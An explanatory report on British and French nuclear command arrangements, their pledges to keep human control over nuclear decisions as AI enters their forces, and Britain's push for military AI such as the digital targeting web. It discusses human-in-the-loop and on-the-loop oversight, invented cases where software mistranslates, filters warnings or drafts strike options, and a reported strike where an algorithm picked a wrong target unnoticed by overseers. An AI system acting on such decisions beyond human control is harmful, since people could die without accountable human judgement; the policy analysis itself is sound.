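# British and French nuclear deterrence and artificial intelligence

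## Who can order a British or French nuclear strike, and how

The United Kingdom and France are the two nuclear-armed states of western Europe. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, alongside China, Russia and the United States. Each keeps a comparatively small arsenal, most of it at sea, to deter attack by threatening unbearable damage in return. Both are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and in 2022 both joined the United States in promising to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Judging that promise requires knowing who makes such decisions now, on whose advice, and how an order gets from a leader to a submarine.

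A nuclear command system consists of the people, sensors, computers, procedures and communication links that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Specialists call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Rocha (2024), in *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)*, writes that every such system faces a dilemma because the weapons must always work when the leader orders their use, but must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim can undermine the other. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from the capital stops a rogue captain from firing, but it also stops a loyal captain from firing if the capital is destroyed before the code is sent.

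### The two forces

Britain carries all its own nuclear weapons on four nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs, or SNLEs in French). They sail from the Clyde in Scotland, and a 2026 UK government booklet describes them as a minimum deterrent assigned to the defence of NATO. Britain has kept at least one such submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Another is always in overhaul and unable to deploy, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The submarines and warheads are British, but the Trident II D5 missiles come from the United States. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* notes that Britain is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to rely on a single weapon system.

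Nobody outside government can give a firm count of British warheads. In 2010 and 2015 ministers planned to cut the stockpile to 180. In 2021 they instead raised its upper limit to 260, and SIPRI records that officials then admitted Britain had never reached 180. That year the government also stopped publishing how many warheads and missiles it keeps operational. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates that Britain has about 225 warheads, with about 120 available for use. Its country page, *United Kingdom*, gives a maximum of 40 per submarine.

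In 2025 the British government decided to take on a second nuclear role by buying F-35A fighters and joining NATO's dual-capable aircraft mission, in which allied air forces train to deliver American nuclear bombs. Britain has had no air-delivered nuclear role since 1998, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United Kingdom*, an online reference page. The command arrangements differ from those for Trident because the bombs remain American and the American president would have to release them. In a 2026 pamphlet, *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, the King's College London professor Wyn Bowen argues for a second sovereign system, meaning one that London alone would control.

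France has two kinds of nuclear force and builds both itself. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces (June 2026 edition), lists four missile submarines at Île Longue in Brittany, at least one of which is always at sea. Their M51 missiles have a range of about 10,000 kilometres, and the newest version entered service in autumn 2025 with a new warhead. In a speech at Île Longue on 2 March 2026, President Macron said that one submarine carries nearly a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*).

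The airborne force has two squadrons with more than twenty two-seat Rafale fighters, each able to carry one ASMPA-R supersonic nuclear missile. Tanker aircraft extend their range. Naval Rafales can carry the same missile from the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, but only when the President activates that force. From 2008 France declared fewer than 300 warheads. Macron has since ordered an increase and ended publication of the figure, so the current total is unknown.

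### The British order

Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a UK government explainer, states this rule and adds that Britain would consider using the weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. Britain is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them. No Act of Parliament sets out a procedure. The power falls under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name. The Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, is the Prime Minister's senior military adviser, but no public rule requires the Prime Minister to consult him, the Cabinet or anybody else.

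The best-informed public account comes from John Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on British nuclear command between 2008 and 2014. Gower (2020) uses only public information. He writes that command was "complex and multi-layered" before submarines took over the deterrent in the late 1960s. Authority to release the weapons lay with the Prime Minister, with ministers nominated as deputies or, as a last resort, with the commander of the bomber force. It is secret whom, if anyone, the current Prime Minister has nominated.

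Declassified plans for Polaris, the missile that preceded Trident, give the clearest picture of how the order would reach the submarines. A closed-circuit television link joined Downing Street to the naval headquarters at Northwood, on the edge of London, so that the officer controlling the submarines could see the Prime Minister give the order. If the link failed, the Prime Minister would send a code for Northwood to check. Northwood would then have the firing message broadcast by very-low-frequency radio. Its waves penetrate a little way into seawater, so a submerged boat can listen without surfacing or giving away its position by replying.

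Retired officers have described similar arrangements for Trident. Two people authenticate the message at each stage, and two officers do so again on board, using codes from a safe. The captain then gives permission to fire, and the weapon engineer officer pulls the trigger. The Ministry of Defence has maintained that the whole process uses British codes and British equipment. The codes, the current communication links and the exact procedure are secret, and outsiders can only infer how much of the Polaris design survives.

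Each new British Prime Minister writes letters of last resort, one for each submarine, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and no contact is possible. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), from the Italian news site Il Post, called this one of a new premier's least known and most important tasks. The Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2015 that the letters exist. In 2016 the *Guardian* reported four supposed options for what they tell the captain to do: put the boat under American command, if there still is one; sail to Australia; retaliate; or use their own judgment. The journalist Tom Pashby asked the government in July 2026 for documents that would confirm the list. Pashby's *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* (2026) reports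 that the Cabinet Office replied on 17 August that it holds the information but is withholding it on grounds of national security.

Public information supports two inferences. First, the crew must have the physical means to launch on board, because an instruction to retaliate would be pointless if they needed a fresh code from London. This implies that discipline and the two-person procedures, more than any remote lock, prevent an unauthorised launch. Second, if the reported fourth option is real, a Prime Minister can leave the choice to a naval officer. A human would still decide, but the Prime Minister, officially the only person who can authorise a strike, would have delegated the decision rather than made it.

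### The French order

The French President's nuclear authority has a written basis. The 1958 constitution makes the President head of the armed forces, and a 1964 decree, issued as the first nuclear bombers went on alert, gave the President authority over the nuclear forces. Governments revised the decree in 1996 and 2010 and reaffirmed that authority each time, as Rocha recounts. The ministry's brochure calls the President the sole decision-maker on nuclear use, doctrine and the size of the arsenal, and bases that responsibility on the President's direct election by universal suffrage.

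The chief of the President's military staff and the chief of the defence staff would take part in the President's deliberations, according to Rocha, and the President would very probably consult the Defence and National Security Council, which includes the Prime Minister and senior ministers. None of them has a binding vote. The President would then pass the order to the chief of the defence staff from the Jupiter command post under the Élysée Palace. Article 5 of the 1996 decree makes that officer responsible for having the necessary operations carried out and ensuring that the forces execute the order.

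General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the defence staff, described the job to a parliamentary committee in January 2023. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, du général d’armée Thierry Burkhard* (2023), the chief prepares the plans for nuclear use, sets the forces' operational directives, checks their readiness and reports on it to the President. A nuclear forces operations centre and the three commanders of the submarine, air and carrier forces work under him. A President in the Jupiter post would therefore choose among options that officers had worked out long before the crisis.

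A separate chain of control runs alongside the chain of command. The defence code, which collects French military law, places this "government control" under the Prime Minister, who answers for it to the President. It has three parts:

- the integrity of the weapons and their supporting systems, which means protecting them;
- the conformity of use, which means that the forces can act only as the President has directed;
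- the engagement of the forces, which means that the order can be given at any time, and only by the legitimate authority.

Rocha adds that the armed forces minister supervises control of engagement and the chief of the defence staff supervises control of conformity. Each step from the presidential decision to the missile needs authentication and engagement codes.

A dedicated network called RETIAIRE carries the order. It draws on RAMSES, a hardened military network that also handles conventional operations. If both failed, a last-resort system, SYDEREC, would use its own antennas and tethered balloons spread across the country. Naval transmitting stations at Rosnay, Sainte-Assise and La Régine reach the submarines, with a back-up at Kerlouan. The air force receives its orders through Taverny and Lyon-Mont-Verdun. France renovated the submarine links by 2020 and has been preparing a successor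 to RAMSES, called ANUBIS, since 2022. Rocha sees the shared use of RAMSES as a weak point because an enemy who struck it in a conventional war might appear to be cutting the President off from the nuclear forces.

For aircraft, the order comes at the end of a long and partly visible sequence. Crews set aircraft aside for the mission, move them to the nuclear air bases, load the missiles and take off. The raid can be called off until the President gives the engagement order. A submarine's preparations to fire are not visible in this way.

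Scholars disagree about how centralised the French system is. Giles Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, two American specialists on nuclear command, have treated France as a case of delegated control, in which the military holds standing authority. Rocha sides with French analysts who describe an assertive model, in which the political leader keeps control in peace and war. The published law supports Rocha's reading, but it does not settle what would happen after a strike on Paris. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate takes over if the presidency falls vacant. France has not made public how fast that could happen in a nuclear war or who would hold the codes in the meantime, and it has disclosed nothing like Britain's letters of last resort. It is also unclear from the public record whether the chief of the defence staff is an indispensable link in the chain of command or only a supervisor.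 The brochure refers to systems that let the President send orders directly to the forces, while the decree makes the chief responsible for the execution of those orders.

### Why neither country has to answer at once

A state whose missiles sit in fixed silos may fear losing them to a surprise attack. Its leader then faces what strategists call "use it or lose it", and may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This leaves only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war.

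Britain has no land-based nuclear missiles, and France has dismantled the ones it had. A submarine on patrol should survive an attack on its homeland, so the prime minister or president can wait until an attack has happened, establish who was responsible and then retaliate. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* said Britain's patrolling submarines were at several days' notice to fire and that their missiles had not been aimed at any state since 1994. At that notice, the submarines could not launch on warning of an attack without Britain first raising their readiness.

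France publishes no comparable figure. Its President can raise or lower the alert level of all or part of the forces, openly or discreetly. Rocha argues that the short, centralised chain of command exists partly to make a rapid reply possible. The submarines also give France the option of waiting before it replies. The ministry's brochure bases the French second strike on the submarine at sea, which makes a reply credible even after a surprise attack.

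The argument depends on the submarine staying hidden, which new sensors may make harder, and on its being able to receive an order after the attack. Burkhard told the deputies that deterrence is impossible without the means to transmit orders, and called those means a major investment priority. Britain uses its letters of last resort to prepare for the possibility that no order can reach the submarine.

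Being able to wait helps a leader respond to a nuclear attack, but neither country promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to one. France accepts that it might use them first. Its doctrine includes a single, unrepeatable nuclear warning shot, meant to show an aggressor who had misjudged France's vital interests that the nature of the conflict had changed. A President considering that shot while losing a conventional war would be under time pressure from the enemy's advance, which a hidden submarine would not slow.

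### The Northwood Declaration and the Île Longue speech

On 10 July 2025 Starmer and Macron issued a joint statement on nuclear policy, the *Northwood Declaration* (UK government, 2025). It says that the two countries' nuclear forces are independent but can be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries. It repeats a 1995 statement that a threat to the vital interests of one country would also threaten those of the other. It also creates a Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, to coordinate policy, capabilities and operations.

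Before the Northwood Declaration, Britain had never publicly considered coordinating its nuclear forces with any country but the United States, and France had never publicly stated that it could coordinate its own with anyone, according to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025). The UK-France Nuclear Steering Group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration*. That winter, British officials watched Operation Poker, an exercise in which the French air force simulates a nuclear raid. France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, called their presence unprecedented in the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' interview *Time for Strategic Clarity*. Neither government has published what coordination would mean in a crisis. It could range from telephone calls to arranging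 submarine patrols together, but the British and French leaders would still give separate orders.

At Île Longue on 2 March 2026, Macron ordered more warheads, the first increase since 1992 according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. His reasons were improving missile defences, the possibility that adversaries might act together, and proliferation. He also ended the publication of warhead numbers, to stop speculation. A month later, Emmanuelle Maitre of the Paris-based Foundation for Strategic Research told deputies that this brought France into line with Britain's practice since 2021. She also noted that the phrase "strict sufficiency" had dropped out of the doctrine, although she thought the principle had not changed (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse de M. Olivier Zajec*, 2026).

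The main new policy in the speech was forward deterrence (*dissuasion avancée*), which involves European partners in French deterrence. Partners may join French nuclear exercises, support nuclear operations with conventional forces and, when circumstances call for it, host French strategic aircraft. This dispersal, which Macron compared to an archipelago, would complicate an enemy's planning. He ruled out sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution. France alone will define its vital interests, and it offers no guarantee in the strict sense, on the ground that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold.

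The idea that those interests reach beyond French soil is old. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, traces it to a 1972 white paper and notes that later French attempts to discuss it with neighbours often achieved little. This time neighbours responded, and Macron named eight partners: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. By June the ministry's brochure had added Norway. Olivier Zajec, a professor of political science in Lyon, told the same committee that some foreign commentators were mistaken to see all this as a loosening of French independence. The texts support him on who gives the order.

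The third element was conventional support (*épaulement* in French), meaning non-nuclear forces strong enough to handle a war before it reaches the nuclear threshold. Macron found Europe badly short of early warning of missiles, air defence and long-range strike. The warning project, a Franco-German scheme called JEWEL, will combine satellites and radars. Vautrin described a planned command centre that would combine and analyse the observations and alert decision-makers in all the partner states. The brochure presents JEWEL as a defence against conventional ballistic missiles. However, a sensor that detects a launch cannot determine what the warhead contains, so the same alerts would presumably reach leaders who also hold nuclear authority.

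Forward deterrence depends on the French president's choice, and Macron's term ends in May 2027. His successor could restate, narrow or drop it. Britain has already changed prime ministers since the Northwood Declaration.

### Automation, AI and the human role

The term AI covers very different kinds of software, and a nuclear command system could use them in many places. *Rule-based automation* follows instructions that a programmer has written in advance. For example, a program in a submarine's radio room might compare the code in an incoming message with a stored one and reject the message if the two differ, and engineers could trace exactly why it was rejected.

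*Machine learning* is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. After training on thousands of infrared recordings, such a program could distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlight on high cloud. Its developers can measure its error rate on recordings similar to the training recordings, but they know much less about how it would perform in a real nuclear attack, because no recordings of one exist. *Generative models* are machine learning programs that produce new text, images or computer code. One could condense several hundred intelligence reports into a single page for a Prime Minister in a crisis, but it could omit the crucial report or add something that none of them contained.

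Any of these techniques can be used for *decision support*, in which software sorts, summarises or recommends and a person decides. A display that estimates where an incoming missile will land, or ranks possible responses for a President to choose from, is decision support even if it uses a simple formula.

Two further terms describe what a system may do without a person. A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until somebody approves. A missile, for example, stays in its tube until officers have authenticated the order and fired it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself, but a person can stop it. A communications network might reroute a President's order around a destroyed transmitter while an operator watches, and the message would go through even if the operator did nothing.

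## The official position that AI may assist but people must decide

Neither Britain nor France has ruled out AI in its nuclear command system, but both promise that people will keep control of nuclear weapons and of decisions to use them, whatever the software does. Britain has stated this position almost in those words. France's position is inferred, because it has joined its allies in promising human control and has published no ban on the software. The whole position fits into a few sentences, so their exact wording matters a great deal.

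### How the wording developed

Britain moved first, in June 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence promised in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The ministry also urged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of national statements last reviewed in July 2026.

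Six weeks later France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the NPT review conference, where the treaty's members periodically assess how it is working. Most of the paper concerns disarmament, testing and the war in Ukraine. The 2022 commitment to human control is the seventh of nine items on a list of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...".

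The joint paper never mentions AI, so the commitment applies to any technology, including simple rule-based automation that has been in service for decades. The three governments were not promising to remove any existing systems. They described the commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy", which implies that they thought those systems already complied.

The same formula appeared in a document about AI in 2024, when a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced the Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" and otherwise repeats the 2022 wording exactly. Britain, France and the United States endorsed it, as did Pakistan.

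British ministers have kept to the sentence from the national strategy in Parliament. The defence minister Baroness Goldie repeated it in the House of Lords in March 2023, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record. Peers were discussing a fail-safe review, an independent check on whether nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

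In February 2025, Lord West of Spithead, a retired admiral who once headed the Royal Navy, asked more pointedly what work was under way, and by whom, to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications. He also asked whether the government had commissioned research to identify and manage high-risk uses. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reproduces the 20 February reply from Lord Coaker, a defence minister. Coaker said that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that the government does not discuss nuclear command and control in detail. He added that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, and ended with the 2022 sentence.

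Coaker confirmed that there was research into risks but did not answer the question about integration. The UK Defence Journal, a British news site, covered the reply under the headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, but Coaker had not confirmed this. He promised human political control while allowing for AI in strategic systems.

Members of Parliament have since asked narrower questions. In May 2025 one asked whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or nuclear policy. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that routine deterrence operations continued to meet the highest standards and controls, according to another *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) page on Parallel Parliament. He used the same words in March 2026 when asked about AI safeguards on the submarine patrols, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026). By then the ministry had changed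 its original phrase "any use of AI" to "any potential application of artificial intelligence". Neither phrase establishes whether AI is in use, though the new one could be a hint that it is not yet, or could just be a drafter's preference.

Both countries restated their nuclear policies for the 2026 NPT conference. The United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) repeats that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and adds that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". Its account of British doctrine and risk reduction does not mention AI, although the introduction says Britain is alert to the risks of new technologies. The government published the final version, the *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), on 26 February 2026. In a written statement the same day, republished by Parallel Parliament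 (2026), the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty listed advances in disruptive technologies among the developments that had increased nuclear risks, but he did not name AI.

France appears not to have published a sentence of its own that matches the British one. In March 2025 it sent the treaty's preparatory committee a report on its record, titled *Доклад, представленный Францией в контексте действий 5, 20 и 21 Заключительного документа* (2025) in the UN's Russian edition. The disarmament section, which also covers nuclear doctrine, does not mention AI. In it, France refers to the 2022 joint paper and promises to keep applying and promoting its contents. The Arms Control Association records that France's final report for the 2026 conference noted the 2022 commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". The association's entry for France lists only that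 report, the joint paper and the Seoul Blueprint. Its entry for Britain also includes the national AI strategy.

In its analysis *TNP 2026* (2026), ICAN France, the French branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, complained on 22 May that the last draft of the conference's final document had weakened the references to human control and to the risks of AI.

### Why the governments take this position

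Both governments leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to one elected leader, and their 2025 reports describe this as political control. This arrangement suggests a concern for accountability, since voters and parliaments can hold a leader, but not software, responsible for that decision.

Credibility is a less straightforward reason for leaving the decision to people. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, an aggressor holds back because it is certain to suffer unacceptable damage. Taken alone, that argument would favour automatic retaliation, since a machine would not hesitate. But both governments also want an enemy to be unsure what would provoke them. France's 2025 report explains that the country leaves the conditions for nuclear use unspecified so that a potential aggressor cannot calculate the risks of an attack. Britain's draft report defends "deliberate ambiguity"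 on the grounds that it strengthens deterrence. Software that took the decision would need some threshold, and an enemy could try to discover it and stay just below. A leader's judgement is harder to work out. Neither government makes this argument about AI explicitly, but it follows from the value they place on ambiguity.

The reason for not banning AI altogether is that it could give leaders better information. In the joint paper, the three governments promised a deliberate process that gives leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. Software that sorts information faster could leave more of that time for thinking. A speaker in a House of Lords debate on 19 April 2024, republished by Parallel Parliament (2024), said machine learning could help early-warning systems detect attacks and help analysts compare intelligence from different sources. The speaker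 still wanted an international agreement to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. People on both sides can therefore agree that the benefits are real while disagreeing about whether they are worth the risks.

Finally, the governments argue that they cannot be more specific. Coaker called silence on the details of command and control a long-standing policy. In its 2025 report, France accepted only limited openness about its safeguards against unauthorised use because they are so sensitive. The military case for this is sound, since an enemy who knew which software handled warnings or orders would know what to attack. In the joint paper, the three governments offered transparency about policy, doctrine and budgets, but did not include command procedures. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the published statements alone.

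### What the words cover

Other governments have used different wording from Britain and France. The Arms Control Association quotes a joint affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 and a report the Trump administration issued for the 2026 conference.

| Text | What people keep | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control" | Britain's nuclear weapons, at all times |
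| Joint paper, July 2022, and Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | "human control and involvement" | actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control" | the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US national report, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" | informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use, in all cases |

"Human political control" refers to the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The British draft report and the French report of 2025 both explain political control by identifying the one leader who can authorise use. The word "political" distinguishes that leader from the officers who carry out orders, and "human" adds a distinction from machines. By that definition, Britain would keep its promise as long as the Prime Minister gave the order, even if software had written the Prime Minister's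 entire briefing and no operator had handled the order on its way to the submarine.

The joint wording covers more than the British sentence. "Informing" applies to the information that reaches a leader before the decision, and "executing" applies to the steps that follow it. The difference would be clearest if a Prime Minister addressed a letter of last resort to an onboard computer instead of the submarine's captain, and the computer would fire the missiles by itself if communication from London stopped. The British sentence might allow this, because the Prime Minister could claim to have exercised human political control in advance. The 2022 commitment would still forbid it, because nobody would be involved in executing the decision.

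The 2022 commitment says that people must control the actions that inform a decision and those that execute it, but it does not list the decision itself. The governments probably thought the word "sovereign" and their national rules made human control of the decision obvious. Biden and Xi, by contrast, named the decision but not the actions that inform or execute it.

The scope of the commitment depends on the word "critical", which the three governments did not define. They might mean any action that would change the decision if it went wrong. A routine task could then suddenly become critical, as when a weather report is used to explain a strange radar signal. Or they might mean a fixed list of functions, such as authenticating an order, that engineers mark as critical when they design the system. A fixed list would be easier to apply but could miss tasks like the weather report. If such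 a list exists, neither Britain nor France has published it. The American report of 2026 drops the word and applies its promise "in all cases".

"Involvement" is vaguer still. A person who presses a button to acknowledge a message is involved, whether or not they understand it. The governments paired the word with "control", so token participation should not be enough. But they did not specify whether the human must be in the loop, meaning the system needs their approval before it can act, or on the loop, meaning they can only stop it. The American text specifies a human in the loop, the stricter arrangement. Britain and France could meet the joint wording with either, at least for some tasks.

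None of these sentences bars AI from a nuclear command system. The British wording, "regardless of any use", implies that AI might be used in one. The Ministry of Defence also defines AI broadly, as any of a family of technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring intelligence, especially when they learn from data. The European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) quotes this definition. According to the Arms Control Association, there are still no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear-armed states are not holding active talks on how to put human control into practice.

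### Four invented cases

The following four cases are invented, and no public evidence shows that either country uses AI in these ways. In each case the Prime Minister or President makes the final decision, which satisfies a narrow reading of the British sentence but is not enough to meet the 2022 commitment.

Suppose that during a crisis, British intelligence records a call between two officers of a hostile state's missile force. Software translates one line as "we fire at dawn", where a linguist would have written "we are ready to fire at dawn". If this line is the main evidence of a coming attack, the translation is critical to informing the Prime Minister, and a person must have control over it. Someone who knows the language and listens to the recording clearly meets that requirement. An analyst who reads only the English is involved but cannot catch the mistake, and the official wording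 does not make clear whether that is enough.

The software may translate thousands of calls a day, and nobody knows in advance which one will matter. If a mistranslation makes a vital call look harmless, an analyst may never see it. To control that risk, linguists would have to test the software beforehand or keep checking samples of the calls it had set aside, but the commitment mentions neither.

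Satellites and radars produce many detections, most of them harmless. Software scores each one and puts the most likely missile launches at the top of a duty officer's screen. Few things are more critical to a nuclear decision than a warning of attack, so the commitment applies here on any reasonable reading. An officer would therefore have to judge the warning before it was reported to the President as fact.

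It is less clear whether the commitment allows software to hide detections below a certain score, since the software would in effect be deciding, without a person, that those signals are not attacks. On a strict reading, a person must be able to see them. But sensors have long filtered out noise automatically, and the governments regarded their existing practice as compliant, so they presumably accept some filtering, though how much is unknown. The commitment also calls the decision sovereign without specifying the nationality of the person involved. Under JEWEL, the planned Franco-German warning scheme, the person who checks an alert might be German while the decision belongs to the French President.

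A French President might ask for ways to respond to an attack on French forces, and a generative model might draft three strike options from existing plans and the latest intelligence. Officers would correct the text and take it to the President, who would pick one. The drafting looks critical because the options inform the decision directly and a President is unlikely to order something that nobody has proposed. Officers must therefore control it.

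The officers have weak control if they approve a finished draft without ever learning which options the model left out. They would have more control if they drew up the options first and used the model only to check them. Both arrangements put a person between the software and the President, and the commitment does not distinguish between them.

The 2022 commitment may also not cover plans drawn up years before a crisis. It mentions informing and executing but not planning, so a government could argue that peacetime planning with AI falls outside it. France treats planning as separate from the decision and its execution. When it defended forward deterrence at the NPT conference on 1 May 2026, it repeated Macron's refusal to share any of the three with other governments.

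If an enemy damaged a transmitter after the Prime Minister ordered a strike, software could choose another route for the message to the submarine. Choosing the route is part of executing the decision, and it is critical because the order fails if the message does not arrive. The commitment clearly forbids software that could, by itself, create an order or change its contents. The Prime Minister still gives the order, and officers on board still authenticate it before they fire.

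The commitment is less clear about the steps in between. If it requires a human in the loop at every step, somebody must approve any new route for the order, which could delay it, or stop it if the operators are dead. If a human on the loop is enough, the software can reroute the order while an operator watches. The governments may even think it enough to have people at the two ends, with nobody supervising the middle. An automatic network would make a real order more likely to arrive, while an extra approval would give people another chance to notice that something had gone wrong.

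## Britain's rapid adoption of military AI with its allies

The 2022 commitment concerns nuclear decisions and leaves Britain free to use AI in the rest of its armed forces. Ministers want to adopt it there quickly and see Ukraine and the United States as the fastest way to get it. Most of the software is for conventional war, but it still matters to the nuclear commitment because one ministry writes the rules for all military AI, and because software that sorts intelligence for a general may also affect what a Prime Minister hears in a crisis.

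### The case for speed

The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 contains Britain's promise of human political control, but its purpose was much wider. The Ministry of Defence wanted to become the most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation of its size in AI, according to *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade body. A new Defence AI Centre would spread the technology through the forces.

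The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for an immediate shift towards autonomy, meaning machines that pursue a goal without a person directing each move. Ministers then promised more than £4 billion for such machines, according to the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*.

A year later they raised the sum to over £5 billion in *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), which sets out £298 billion of defence spending over four years. The £5 billion includes £1.5 billion for a navy that mixes crewed ships with uncrewed vessels, and £1.6 billion for army drones and an AI targeting project called ASGARD.

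The plan names four smaller programmes devoted to AI. Taskforce RAID, a new team that develops AI for the front line, and Project FRONTIER, which supplies decision support software, get £100 million each. Software for army commanders gets £80 million, and AI that sorts underwater surveillance data gets £20 million. Together, the four programmes make up about a thousandth of the defence budget. The ministry says AI is also part of much larger programmes, but it gives no total, so outsiders cannot tell how much Britain spends on military AI.

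The government's argument for speed starts from the war in Ukraine. Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, told a Washington audience in October 2026 that a $650 drone can destroy a $4 million tank, and that military power now depends on who can innovate fastest and produce at scale. He cited RAVEN, a ground-launched missile system that industry designed and delivered in four months from a two-sentence requirement. He wants to cut the time from concept to contract from six years to two for new equipment, and from three years to one for adapting existing equipment, according to *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026).

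Britain needs allies for military AI because it lacks some of the necessary data and technology. Ukraine has years of recordings from a modern battlefield, and the United States has the leading technology companies. Britain also expects to fight beside American forces, so the two countries' systems must be able to exchange data. The ministry also argues that allies who trust each other's testing will hesitate less to use each other's AI.

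Streeting's examples are strong evidence for building drones and missiles quickly, since a missile's fault is obvious when it misses. Faults in software that advises people can be harder to see. The ministry's own rulebook for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024), warns that believable but wrong output from generative models could mislead operators into poor decisions. A commander might act on such output for months without discovering the error, so rapid delivery is a weaker test of this kind of software.

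### Linking sensors, headquarters and weapons

The digital targeting web is meant to let any British sensor find a target for any British weapon. Ministers announced it in 2025 and promised more than £1 billion, according to the UK Government's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. They now budget £1.8 billion for it over four years, plus £5.5 billion for the "digital backbone", the networks and computing on which it will run. They expect the web to reach full capability between 2030 and 2035, after spending at least £17 billion more on the two programmes.

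The UK Ministry of Defence describes three kinds of participant in its planned Digital Targeting Web: sensors, "deciders" and "effectors", its word for weapons and other means of attack. In an example from UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command*, a ship's radar or a satellite identifies a threat and an F-35 jet or a drone destroys it. Today the radar operator and the pilot may belong to different services with separate networks. The web would put their data in a shared cloud system cleared for secret material. The ministry promised the first usable version of that system for late 2026.

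A hypothetical strike shows how the parts might fit together. A satellite photographs a vehicle under some trees. Software trained to recognise military equipment identifies it as a probable missile launcher, and other software matches it with drone video from an hour earlier. The system calculates that a jet could reach the vehicle in twenty minutes and a rocket in four. An officer at a headquarters looks at the images, checks for civilians and friendly troops, and approves the jet, the rocket or neither.

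The investment plan does not specify how much that officer must see, or for how long. The general rule is "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, which is looser than requiring a human in the loop. For some weapons, the ministry could meet this rule by having a person set the area, time limit and permitted targets in advance.

The officer could use the time the software saves to check the target. But commanders could also use it to fire sooner, and the ministry's stated aim is to strike faster than its adversaries.

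An officer's approval may not stop an AI system's mistake. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an American strike on a school during the Iran war. According to reports, an algorithm picked the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to notice the error.

British forces have tested parts of the web. The army used it as part of Project ASGARD during Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, which involved hundreds of soldiers, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*. In an earlier trial under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, drones from all three countries flew together and exchanged data and control. A joint team retrained the AI and loaded the new version onto the drones. The UK Government reported that the technology cut the time needed to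 identify enemy targets.

These trials are good evidence that the parts can work together and that they save time. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because an enemy in a real war would use decoys, jam signals and hide equipment in ways an exercise can only partly imitate.

### Software for planners

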